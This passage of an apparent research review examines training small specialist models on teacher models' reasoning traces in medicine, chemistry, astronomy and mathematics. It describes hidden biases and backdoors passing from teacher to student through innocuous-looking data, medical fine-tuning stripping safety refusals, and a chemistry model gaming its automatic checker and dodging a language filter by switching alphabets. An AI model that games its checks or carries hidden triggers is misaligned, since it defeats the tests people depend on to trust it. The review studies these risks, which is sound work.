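A project may not need to fine-tune on the traces. Ferrazzi and colleagues gave a Qwen3 8B that had not been fine-tuned two traces from their archive whose questions resembled the one it had to answer. It averaged 67.5 per cent, compared with 63.0 after fine-tuning and 67.1 with both fine-tuning and retrieved traces. For a hospital with a saved archive, looking up relevant traces could be cheaper than training and just as effective, at least on exam questions.

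### What exam scores can show

Exam scores are a good way to tell whether a change helped when one team tests both versions of a model in the same way, but they are much less reliable for comparisons between papers. Five teams tested the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedQA, and their results range from 72.6 to 77.9 per cent. Teams use different prompts and different programs to find the chosen option in a long reply. Scores also depend on which questions happen to be in the test. For a model that scores around 70 per cent, this gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way on MedQA and about 6 points on a test of 200 questions.

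The same model can also score very differently on different exams. On MedXpertQA, m1's 7-billion-parameter student improved from 12.2 to 19.8 per cent. It comfortably passes the licensing exam but still gets about four in five of these harder questions wrong.

A model can also reach the right answer through incorrect medical reasoning. The MedReason paper includes a MedXpertQA question about a woman with diabetes who feels full early and vomits food hours after eating. These are signs of gastroparesis, in which the stomach empties too slowly. The trained student correctly chose to add the drug dapagliflozin, and the paper labels its reasoning accurate. Yet the student attributed her symptoms to high blood sugar, put dapagliflozin in the wrong class of drugs and cited cholesterol results that aren't in the question. It also said that semaglutide blocks a receptor that the drug activates. HuatuoGPT-o1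 recognised the gastroparesis and classified dapagliflozin correctly, but chose a different drug and received no credit. Jiang and colleagues have audited such reasoning step by step.

Ferrazzi and colleagues had eleven doctors review 75 answers from their best student model. The doctors found that its main weakness was limited medical knowledge, along with a tendency to focus on one detail and overlook the patient's history. In one case, a man had fallen two metres and had tingling in his thigh and altered feeling in his feet. The model's answer was to sit him up to examine his neck, which could have made a spinal injury worse. This answer lost one point on the exam, the same as a harmless mistake would have.

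### Test questions in the training data

A student may also do well because it trained on the test questions. BrainHealthAI warns in its model's documentation that MedReason's traces draw on questions from MedXpertQA, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions from many fields) and the medical part of MMLU.

MedReason's final training set includes 827 questions from MMLU, 666 from MedXpertQA and 57 from Humanity's Last Exam. The paper reports keeping the remaining MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam questions for testing, which would be acceptable if the training and test questions really were separate.

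BrainHealthAI compared its training data with the tests and found overlaps with 30 of the 103 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 35 of the 308 questions in MedBullets, another set of clinical questions. It attributes the overlaps to the MedReason data. Wu and colleagues probably used the same 103 questions, because their scores on Humanity's Last Exam all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 103. If BrainHealthAI's matching is right, the training data was not kept separate from the test questions.

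The overlap is large enough to explain some of MedReason's most striking results. Training on its traces raised one 7-billion-parameter student's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 14.6 to 24.3 per cent, or from 15 correct answers to 25, but 30 of the test questions may have been in the training data. On the five-option version of MedBullets, the best MedReason model's 4.2-point lead over HuatuoGPT-o1 amounts to 13 questions, and 35 questions overlap. Neither result is good evidence of better reasoning until someone repeats the test without the overlapping questions.

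MedQA has much less overlap. BrainHealthAI found only one overlapping question out of 1,273, so leaked questions can't explain the MedQA gains in the first table. Huang and colleagues also checked their traces against their tests and removed 11 examples.

These checks cover only the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data for Llama and Qwen may include exam questions, and a hospital that downloads a base model usually can't check. Testing the same base model before and after fine-tuning reduces the problem, because memorised answers should raise both scores. But learning to write out its reasoning might also make a student model better at recalling memorised answers, and exam scores would not distinguish this from an improvement in medical ability.

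## Audits of the reasoning and habits a student inherits

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that training a small medical model on a teacher's traces improved its answers but made its written reasoning worse.

### More right answers and more wrong steps

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on solutions to MedQA's training questions written by the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. They then sampled 64 answers to each of the 1,273 test questions and took the most common one. By this majority vote, the student's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 84.4 per cent.

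To check the reasoning, they split one trace per question at its numbered points or paragraphs. Another large language model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. It was given the question, the options, the correct answer and that step, but not the rest of the trace, so a plausible overall story couldn't affect the label. It was told to ignore tone, fluency and hedging and to check only whether the medical claim was true. The error rate is the number of wrong steps divided by the total number of wrong and correct steps, which leaves out the roughly 9 per cent labelled uncertain.

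| Author of the traces | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Error rate | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7,081 | 3,117 | 30.6% | 74.7% |
| Student of DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4,058 | 4,113 | 50.3% | 84.4% |
| Student of a weaker teacher | 4,749 | 3,312 | 41.1% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5,700 | 1,194 | 17.3% | Not given |

The student wrote shorter traces after training. Its wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2 per question, while its correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. The error rate rose partly because the student made more mistakes and partly because it left out many true statements it used to make.

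The weaker teacher was Qwen3-14B with extended reasoning switched off. Its student gained less accuracy and lost less reliability, so fine-tuning on traces, regardless of their source, doesn't explain the whole effect. A student can also make far more errors than its teacher, so checking the teacher's traces isn't enough.

### Other students and other exams

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and tests. The accuracies in this table come from one answer per question.

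| Student | Test | Accuracy before and after (%) | Step errors before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | MedQA, 500 questions | 74.6, 80.8 | 31.5, 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | MedQA, 500 questions | 81.8, 84.2 | 22.8, 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA, 500 questions | 66.8, 73.6 | 31.2, 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | MedQA, 500 questions | 48.6, 67.6 | 56.5, 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA | 59.6, 59.4 | 32.2, 49.5 |
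| Qwen3-8B | MedBullets | 53.4, 57.4 | 65.5, 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | School science (ARC-Challenge) | 92.6, 94.6 | 9.2, 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.4, 92.6 | 6.7, 11.3 |

The larger Qwen students also lost reliability, but less than the 8-billion-parameter one did. After training, the 32-billion-parameter student made errors about as often as the 8-billion-parameter model had before training.

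The effect disappeared in school science, where the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. It reversed in Mistral 7B, which knew much less medicine before training and so had more to gain from the teacher's text. That result is less reliable than the others, because the judge rated 15 per cent of the trained Mistral's steps as uncertain. Errors did rise in school mathematics, but the teacher's error rate of 8.8 per cent was higher than the untrained student's, so the student may have copied the teacher's errors.

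Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer gives little indication of whether the explanation is true, and when the student can imitate an expert's style without having the expert's knowledge. Their conclusion fits all the cases, but they drew it from those same few cases and haven't identified what in training causes the errors.

### Where the extra right answers come from

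Most of the gain came from questions the student nearly got right before training. For 196 questions, the correct option had been the second most common among the student's 64 answers, and training made it the most common for 123 of them. Across the whole test, the student's most common answer changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. Training corrected only 7 of the 48 questions where none of the 64 original answers had been right.

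Suppose the untrained student answers the sodium question 64 times, saying "heart failure" 34 times and "too much antidiuretic hormone" 30 times. If training switches three of the "heart failure" answers to "too much antidiuretic hormone", the majority vote changes from wrong to right, although the student has learned very little about sodium.

This also explains why the gain looks so large. Accuracy by majority vote rose by 9.7 points, but the average share of correct answers among the 64 samples rose by only 4.8 points, from 71.4 to 76.2 per cent. When the student gave only its most likely answer, accuracy rose by 3.4 points. A doctor who asks once should expect a gain closer to 3.4 points than to 9.7.

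### How far to trust the judge

These error rates come from one language model marking another's work, and they vary with the judge. The untrained student's error rate was 30.6 per cent when judged by Kimi-K2.6, but 18.2 and 9.7 per cent when judged by two smaller models on a subset of 500 questions. The 50.3 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of how many of the student's statements are false.

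The comparison before and after training is more reliable because the same judge marked both versions. Both smaller judges also found an increase of about 8 points, but this adds only weak support because they marked more than half of the steps as uncertain. If all of those steps were correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for the other.

The checks on Kimi-K2.6 as a judge are more convincing. Its judgments might have been biased towards the untrained student's numbered lists over the trained student's smooth prose, so Jiang and colleagues had the lists rewritten as prose and the prose as lists. The error rate was still 26.1 per cent for the untrained student and 47.7 per cent for the trained one. When they hid the correct answer from the judge, the rates were 28.8 and 46.2 per cent. The increase also remained clear when they split both students' traces into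 pieces by the same rule.

One finding did depend on showing the judge the answer. The error rate in steps that propose or compare diagnoses seemed to double, from 31.1 to 61.8 per cent. With the answer hidden, it rose from 33.2 to 43.3 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. A judge shown the diagnosis may wrongly mark reasonable alternatives as false.

A clinical expert also reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Weighted to represent all the traces, the error rates the expert found were 27.4 per cent for the student before training, 40.7 per cent after it and 2.4 per cent for the teacher. The three rank in the same order as in Kimi-K2.6's results, but the expert's sample is small. If it included 50 steps from each source, the margin of error on the student's 13-point increase would be about 18 points. The expert's review therefore supports the teacher's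 advantage more strongly than it supports the claim that training harmed the student. Together, the checks make a real decline likely, but its size is uncertain.

### When faulty steps matter

Faulty reasoning steps matter most when a doctor reads them. A trace might correctly attribute a patient's low sodium to antidiuretic hormone but contain the false claim that normal fluid volume rules out adrenal failure. That patient would get the right diagnosis, but a doctor who remembered the claim could miss adrenal failure in a later patient.

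Errors in the student's traces also matter when another model trains on those traces. Rejection sampling keeps traces that end in the right answer, so it misses many of these errors. On questions where the student's traces ended correctly both before and after training, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent. A group that loses access to its teacher would therefore do better to reuse the teacher's saved traces than to generate new ones with the student.

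Faulty steps in a reasoning trace do less harm if nobody reads the trace and the answer is checked independently. For example, a chemist who runs a proposed reaction will find out whether it works, whatever reasons the model gave.

It is less clear whether the faulty steps affect the answers. Jiang and colleagues cut off the traces at successive points and measured the probability the student gave to its eventual answer. Before any reasoning, that probability was 0.75 for the untrained student and 0.64 for the trained one, which also settled on its answer later. This suggests the trained student hadn't simply chosen an answer and then justified it.

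*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) suggests the opposite for two other models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a Llama student of DeepSeek-R1. Both scored 0.53, no better than chance, on its measure of whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The two papers used different models and tests, so they may both be right. A false statement in a trace can mislead a reader whether or not the model relied on it.

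### Confidence, invented facts and reworded questions

Jiang and colleagues found that, for final answers, the average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy fell from 9.6 to 3.4 percentage points. This contrasts with Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, which gave some reason to fear that students would be overconfident.

After training, many more of the student's reasoning steps were wrong, but it hedged about as often as before. Steps with words such as "might" or "possibly" were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps, both before and after training. A reader can therefore use hedging to spot the weaker steps within a trace, but not to tell that the student's reasoning has become less accurate overall.

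The audit doesn't separate invented facts from misremembered ones. Most of the errors the clinical expert flagged were substantive medical falsehoods, and MedReason's student also made up cholesterol results. Jiang and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that models tuned for reasoning can make up more facts on tests of factual accuracy.

There is less evidence on reworded questions. The student trained on American exam questions gained nothing on the Indian ones in MedMCQA, so its improvement didn't carry over, but the Indian questions differ in material as well as style. Jiang and colleagues reworded the reasoning but not the questions, so their results can't show whether the student would fail on a familiar case in unfamiliar words. The kidney doctors could easily test this by rewriting their exam cases as ward notes, with every finding unchanged, and counting how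 often the student's diagnosis changes.

### Demographic bias

A specialist might also give different advice to patients who differ only in race or sex. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* measures demographic gaps, with lower scores being better. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 0.09, Med42 (another medical model of the same size) scored 0.16, and the student of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.26. However, HuatuoGPT-o1 was 11 points less accurate than Med42. Learning from a teacher's medical traces evidently doesn't have to produce a more biased model, but these models differ in too many ways to tell what effect the traces had.

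Bias can grow when a student learns from a teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), a study outside medicine, found that a student may amplify the bias left in a partly debiased teacher. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), harmless-looking text from a deliberately biased teacher made students from three model families more biased.

Removing biased text from the training data may not be enough to make a model fair either, so a hospital has to test the finished specialist for bias. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined an older clinical model that had no language-model teacher. About two-thirds of the significant associations it found between patients' demographics and the model's wording contradicted the training text.

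### Loss of refusals after medical training

Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions about subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal doses. A GPT-5 model judged the replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe content in reply to 1.6 per cent of the questions, and three medical models built on it did so for 4.8, 23.9 and 61.2 per cent.

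UltraMedical had the highest figure, giving concrete, usable instructions for harm in 47.5 per cent of its replies. The spread suggests that how developers fine-tune a model matters more than whether they do. The study didn't compare text from teacher models with text from people, so it isn't evidence that teacher models in particular cause the loss.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training text contains nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on MedQA made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to refuse dangerous requests, as did fine-tuning on mathematics or general instructions. The paper's method protects the internal patterns linked to refusal during training. It preserved more refusals than ordinary fine-tuning, with slightly lower accuracy on the new task.

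Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found no overall loss of safety in medical models. They gave 14 medical models and their general counterparts 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models, including the UltraMedical models, followed fewer of the instructions than their counterparts, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

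The two studies' results probably differ because their general models refused harmful requests at different rates before medical training. Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all of the dangerous medical questions, so medical training could remove many refusals. Every Llama model in the robot study followed more than 60 per cent of the harmful instructions, which left fewer refusals to remove.

A hospital could put a separate filter in front of its specialist model. Li and colleagues tested one with only a billion parameters, small enough that a compute cap would hardly affect it. It blocked 1,085 of the 1,100 dangerous questions, but also 74 of 1,000 harmless clinical ones. A blocked question gets no advice, so someone asking about an overdose would not be told where to get the help they need. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score for giving safe and useful guidance from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100.

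### Subliminal learning

A student can pick up a teacher's habits from text that has nothing to do with those habits. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers told a teacher to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out any output that contained anything else, and a student trained only on the remaining numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5 7B. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work used the same method to transmit backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

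The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation. When both models begin with the same parameters, an adjustment that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to bring the rest of its behaviour closer, including its preferences among animals. In a model with different parameters, training on the same numbers leads to different adjustments.

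Several groups reproduced the effect in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced it with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. It argues that the instruction to love cats works much like adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to make a similar addition. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that also process images, and reports that it can grow as the student trains on more of the teacher's output.

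Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that many developers use, including Jiang and colleagues. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

Low-rank adaptation adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a model's existing weights. α scales the addition, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the student had a different system prompt in use than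 in training.

They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports transfer in a Llama model, so a developer can't assume that a given student is immune.

The shared-base condition also has an exception. Jürß and Liò describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which a biased teacher wrote concise answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed every explicit mention of the bias, but it still passed between model families, such as Gemma and GPT. Ordinary prose, including medical traces, probably gives a bias more ways to show than a list of numbers does.

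Jürß and Liò found a way to detect such a bias by comparing the wording of a whole dataset with a clean model's answers to the same questions. When the clean model was a version of the teacher, their method flagged a related topic for 97 per cent of the biases, with 7 per cent false alarms. With other models, it did so for 57 per cent, with 11 per cent false alarms. An archive of traces is therefore easier to check while the teacher is still available. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets in which a single bias affected every answer, so a real archive would probably be harder to check.

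None of these studies trained a clinical specialist. The nearest scientific case is *Mechanist* (2026), which took a teacher with unsafe habits, kept only its safe answers to questions about laboratory work, and trained a 9-billion-parameter student on them. The student still gave unsafe laboratory advice. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes learning from several teachers at once to reduce the influence of any one teacher's peculiarities. It tests this on hidden animal preferences and harmful medical advice.

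Most of the medical student models described so far don't meet the shared-base condition, because DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o don't share a base with the Qwen and Llama models they taught. The condition holds when developers train several experts from one base model and distil them back into it, as many now do. A compute cap could make this more common by pushing developers towards small teachers built on the student's own base. Those teachers would be easier to keep running than a frontier model, but their bad habits would be more likely to reach the student through text that looks harmless.

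## Experiments in chemistry, astronomy and mathematics

In parts of chemistry and mathematics, a program can check new answers, such as a molecule or a proof, whereas a medical answer key covers only the questions that examiners have written. A student model can then train on its own attempts, with the program checking which ones work, and may be able to outperform its teacher.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such programs symbolic verifiers and distinguishes them from learned verifiers, which are models trained to score answers. Symbolic verifiers are as reliable as their rules, but a student trained against a learned verifier may also learn that verifier's mistakes.

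### How FutureHouse built ether0

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model that specialises in organic molecules. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built it from Mistral Small, a general model with 24 billion parameters. Ether0 reads and writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds with ordinary characters, such as CCO for ethanol.

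The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, got less than 1 per cent right on many of the tasks, so rejection sampling would have left almost no traces. Narayanan and colleagues therefore kept traces that ended in wrong answers, as long as the answer was in valid notation and another language model rated the reasoning relevant. They had Mistral Small shorten the traces, then fine-tuned the same model on the 14,021 shortened traces. The traces taught the student to reason about molecules before answering, but could hardly have taught it the right answers.

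Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems. The developers trained seven copies of the student, each on a different group of tasks. A copy attempted each problem four or six times, and a program generally rewarded only answers that were correct and properly formatted. When every attempt at a problem gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, so the student learns almost nothing. This could waste up to 90 per cent of the problems in a batch. The developers reduced the waste by returning to problems that the student had recently got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

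They then collected 186,010 of the copies' correct answers, with the reasoning, and fine-tuned a single model on these and the original traces. Models of the student's own size therefore supplied 13 times as many traces as DeepSeek-R1 did. A last round of reinforcement learning covered all the tasks.

The training would fit within the draft treaty's limits. The published settings imply about 11 million attempts, totaling at most 26 billion tokens. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 operations per parameter, so the reinforcement learning took at most 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the treaty's reporting threshold.

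### Results on open and multiple-choice problems

Ordinary code could check the answers to most of the tasks. If a problem asks for a molecule with a certain formula and chemical group, the code counts the atoms and looks for the group. Many different molecules pass, so the student model can't succeed by memorising one of them.

About 183,000 of the problems had a weaker check, which used a predictive model instead of an experiment. When the student altered a molecule to make it dissolve better, another model estimated the new solubility. When the student proposed a way to make a molecule, a program searched suppliers' catalogues for the ingredients, and a model called the Molecular Transformer predicted what the reaction would produce.

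There was no accurate way to check a new molecule for properties such as scent and toxicity, so the developers instead wrote about 16,000 multiple-choice questions from measured results.

Ether0 had the highest accuracy on every type of open-answer problem, ahead of other chemistry models, four human chemists, and general models such as Claude and o1. In one problem, it worked out the structure of azaleatin, a plant compound, but apparently could not name it and called it "quercetin-C" after a similar molecule. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 failed that problem.

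The comparison with chemists is less impressive than it sounds. Three of the four had doctorates and the other was studying for one, but they had to answer in SMILES and could use only drawing software. Working chemists would look up many of the answers or use a program to get them.

On the multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1 per cent and o1 scored 52.2, though ether0 did better than the general models when each question came with a worked example. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) reports a small test on 75 multiple-choice problems from ether0's dataset, in which ether0 solved 25 and its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, solved 24. The two models were about level on these problems, although ether0 was far ahead on many open ones. Narayanan and colleagues point out that ether0 had far fewer multiple-choice questions to train on, which may explain the difference as well as the type of check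 does.

Ether0 also needed fewer examples than the Molecular Transformer, an older kind of specialist model that isn't a language model. After 46,000 training examples, ether0 predicted the product of a reaction correctly 70 per cent of the time. The Molecular Transformer scored 64.1 per cent after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, and less than 30 per cent when the developers retrained it on their own 60,000. However, ether0 started from a general model already trained on a huge amount of text, so it used fewer reactions but not less data overall.

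An early experiment suggests that ether0 could have been trained without some of DeepSeek-R1's traces. The developers used reinforcement learning alone, without traces, to train a model to plan syntheses. It got nothing right at first but gradually learned to solve some of the problems. They still used DeepSeek-R1's traces for ether0 because these made learning faster.

### Mistakes the checks let through

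Student models trained against a program learn to exploit its weaknesses. When a problem called for a certain number of oxygen atoms, one model added peroxides, which are often unstable. When it had to make a molecule more soluble, it attached hydrazine groups, which drug chemists usually avoid. Neither learned scores nor hand-written rules stopped this.

The developers then required every ring and small cluster of atoms in a proposed molecule to occur in some molecule from their source databases. This worked much better, but it also keeps the model close to chemistry that people have already done, because ether0 received no reward for proposing a new kind of ring, even a good one.

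Some of the checks were also lenient. When the task was to identify a natural compound, the program accepted any molecule similar enough to the real one, so the wrong compound could count as correct.

As the answers improved, the written reasoning got worse, much as Jiang and colleagues found in medicine. It began to include made-up chemicals and words in other alphabets. The developers used GPT-4.1 to filter out bad reasoning before merging the seven copies, which raised test scores by a few percentage points. After the filter removed traces with Arabic characters, the model started using Cyrillic ones.

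Ether0 depended on frontier models for its first traces and on Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword three-quarters of the problems in the last round of training. Neither job requires much chemistry, so an older or smaller model could probably do both.

Outside its training tasks, ether0 is weak. Narayanan and colleagues don't expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry, such as crystal structures. Reinforcement learning also removed Mistral Small's ability to hold a conversation or follow general instructions, and the developers didn't train ether0 to use other software. *Chem-R* (2025), which introduces a rival model, reports low scores for ether0 on other chemistry tests, though its choice of tests may favor its own model. Other models have similar weaknesses. *FGBench* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned for chemistry did poorly on new tasks closely related to their training, and *ChemDIRT*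 (2026) found at least one major weakness in each of the 23 models it tested.

FutureHouse released the checking programs along with the model. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), developers can now use the ether0 tasks in NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's open-source software for reinforcement learning. Another group could train a new chemistry model on these tasks without using DeepSeek-R1 again.

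### AstroSage and questions written from papers

No program can check a general statement about how galaxies form, so the training data for AstroSage relied on the astronomical literature rather than on automatic checks. Language models served mainly to turn that literature into questions and answers.

In *AstroMLab 3*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) first trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 250,000 papers, 30,000 Wikipedia articles and 800 textbooks, a total of 3.3 billion tokens. A language model then wrote more than 11 million question-and-answer pairs from the papers. A language model also rated each pair on correctness, relevance, overall quality and whether it made sense without the paper. The developers kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect ratings.

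*AstroMLab 3* doesn't name the model that wrote the questions, but the method came from an earlier project, *cosmosage* (de Haan, 2024). De Haan cut cosmology papers into passages of 1,800 characters and had an open 34-billion-parameter model write questions about each. A second open model, Mixtral 8x7B, graded the answers against the passage. If an answer scored below 90 per cent, Mixtral wrote a better one, and de Haan dropped the pair if that also fell short. Producing 1.3 million pairs took about 500 hours on A100 chips. Because the passages supplied the facts, neither model needed much knowledge of cosmology.

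AstroSage's developers then fine-tuned the student on the questions and other instructions, and averaged its weights with those of Meta's chat version of Llama to restore some conversational skill. By the usual estimate, training on the papers and the questions took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

AstroSage scored 80.9 per cent on 4,425 multiple-choice questions drawn from review articles kept out of its training, compared with 72.9 for the original Llama and 80.4 for GPT-4o. It cost roughly a thousandth as much to run as the commercial models. Two astronomers from the team scored about 68 per cent on a sample of the questions, but they took only about 30 seconds per question and couldn't look anything up.

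In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) repeated the project with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and added general reasoning traces from a collection published by NVIDIA. They also removed questions that depended on details of a single paper, leaving 3,846 questions.

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 |
| AstroSage 8B | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 |
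| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 88.9 |
| AstroSage 70B | 89.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 90.3 |

The larger AstroSage, finished in May 2025, did about as well as the leading general models of late 2025. The margin of error is about 1 point, so most scores near the bottom of the table are effectively tied. The smaller AstroSage no longer matches GPT-4o. Removing the questions about single papers may have helped GPT-4o, or OpenAI may have improved it between the tests.

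The advantage of the larger model, AstroSage 70B, is mainly its price. De Haan and colleagues estimate that processing the whole online archive of astrophysics papers would cost about $1,000 with AstroSage 70B and $10,000 with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Training it took 211,000 GPU-hours, much more than the 8-billion-parameter version. At the reported speed, that is about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need advance approval under the draft treaty but stay below its post-training limit. Replacing its base model would be harder, because a new 70-billion-parameter model could be trained on only about 2.4 trillion tokens under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

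The questions mostly test recall, and turning on a model's reasoning mode rarely improved its score. De Haan and colleagues say that larger general models remain better at long calculations and multi-step reasoning. The earlier cosmosage model calculated the distance to a galaxy cluster as 1,035 megaparsecs instead of 918, although the general models de Haan tried also made errors. AstroSage 8B was trained on questions that asked for a paper's first author given its catalogue number, but it still couldn't answer them reliably, perhaps because it hadn't seen each fact often enough.

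Checking answers against the source passage is useful but can miss errors. If the model that writes an answer and the model that grades it misread the passage in the same way, the mistake stays in the training data. The developers checked only a small number of the ratings by hand. The papers go back to 2007, so an answer can match its source and still be out of date.

### Mathematical solutions checked against answer keys

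Mathematics has the largest collections of reasoning written by teacher models, partly because many problems have known answers. According to *Nemotron-Math* (2025), the OpenMathReasoning dataset has 3.2 million long solutions to 540,000 competition-level problems.

In a smaller dataset, the length of the solutions depended heavily on which teacher model wrote them. *Learning to Reason* (2025) took 300,000 problems that DeepSeek-R1 had already attempted and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answer them too. A third model checked both answers against the key, and the dataset keeps only the 242,000 problems that both teachers got right. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged about 15,500 tokens and those of gpt-oss-120b about 3,500. Training an 8-billion-parameter student for one pass would therefore take about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and about 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP on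 the gpt-oss-120b solutions.

A model that is given the answer to a problem can also teach an equally capable model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of general models, uses conversations about hard problems between two copies of gpt-oss-120b. The teacher copy uses a reference answer to guide the student copy, which never sees it. The project selected 8.1 million problems with reference answers for these conversations.

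Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, ran an experiment small enough for a university department to repeat easily. DeepSeek-R1 attempted 651 problems from Northern Kentucky University's annual John O'Bryan Mathematics Competition, and a second copy of the model checked the answers against the key. DeepSeek-R1 got 594 right, or 91.4 per cent, and the researchers used only those solutions as training data. They fine-tuned the student, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, on Apple hardware using about 12 gigabytes of memory.

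The student's score on the competition rose from 64.7 to 69.4 per cent, averaged over five training runs. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers all 651 problems, including those from the years used for training. A longer run fitted the training solutions almost perfectly but scored only 67.6 per cent. This is surprising, because a model that had memorised the solutions should have done very well on the problems it had seen.

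MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems, is a fairer test. The student's score rose from 70.1 to 73.1 per cent, a gain of about 15 problems. The five runs agreed closely, but they all used the same 500 problems, so luck in the choice of problems could still account for some of the gain. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored far higher, at 94.0 per cent, even though every solution the student learned from had the right answer.

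Of 197 wrong answers that the researchers examined, 63 contained the right result in a form that the marking system couldn't read, and 16 were rounding or similar slips. When a limit cut the student model's average answer from 220 words to 31, its score fell to 41.9 per cent, though some of those answers may have been cut off before they were finished. Its MATH-500 scores ranged from 93.5 per cent in algebra to 52.1 per cent in intermediate algebra. At this level of accuracy, Baral and colleagues would use it only to draft solutions for a person to review.

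### Proof checkers

A proof checker tests the reasoning as well as the answer, unlike an answer key. Mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, whose compiler accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs and revises them using the compiler's error messages. Its developers trained it on existing and newly created problems, and used reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts per problem, it proved 88.1 per cent of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in Lean, and 90.4 per cent with self-correction. On PutnamBench, which comes from a much harder university competition, it proved 44 problems, more than twice as many as the earlier DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

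Allowing 32 attempts at a proof is useful because the compiler can identify a valid one. A proof checker therefore makes a small model stronger after training as well as during it. Allowing 32 attempts would be misleading in medicine, because a doctor couldn't tell which of the 32 diagnoses was right.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a way to get training data from a prover's own mistakes. The developers sample many proofs of the same statement until they have one that fails and one that compiles. They add a written explanation of the correction and train the prover to turn the failed proof into the correct one. The prover generates the correct proofs itself and the compiler checks them, so no stronger model has to supply them.

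### When a student can pass its teacher

Using a verifier to discard a teacher's mistakes doesn't explain these results very well. Narayanan and colleagues kept the mistakes, and their student still outperformed its teacher. When Baral and colleagues removed every solution with a wrong answer, their student stayed more than 20 points behind its teacher.

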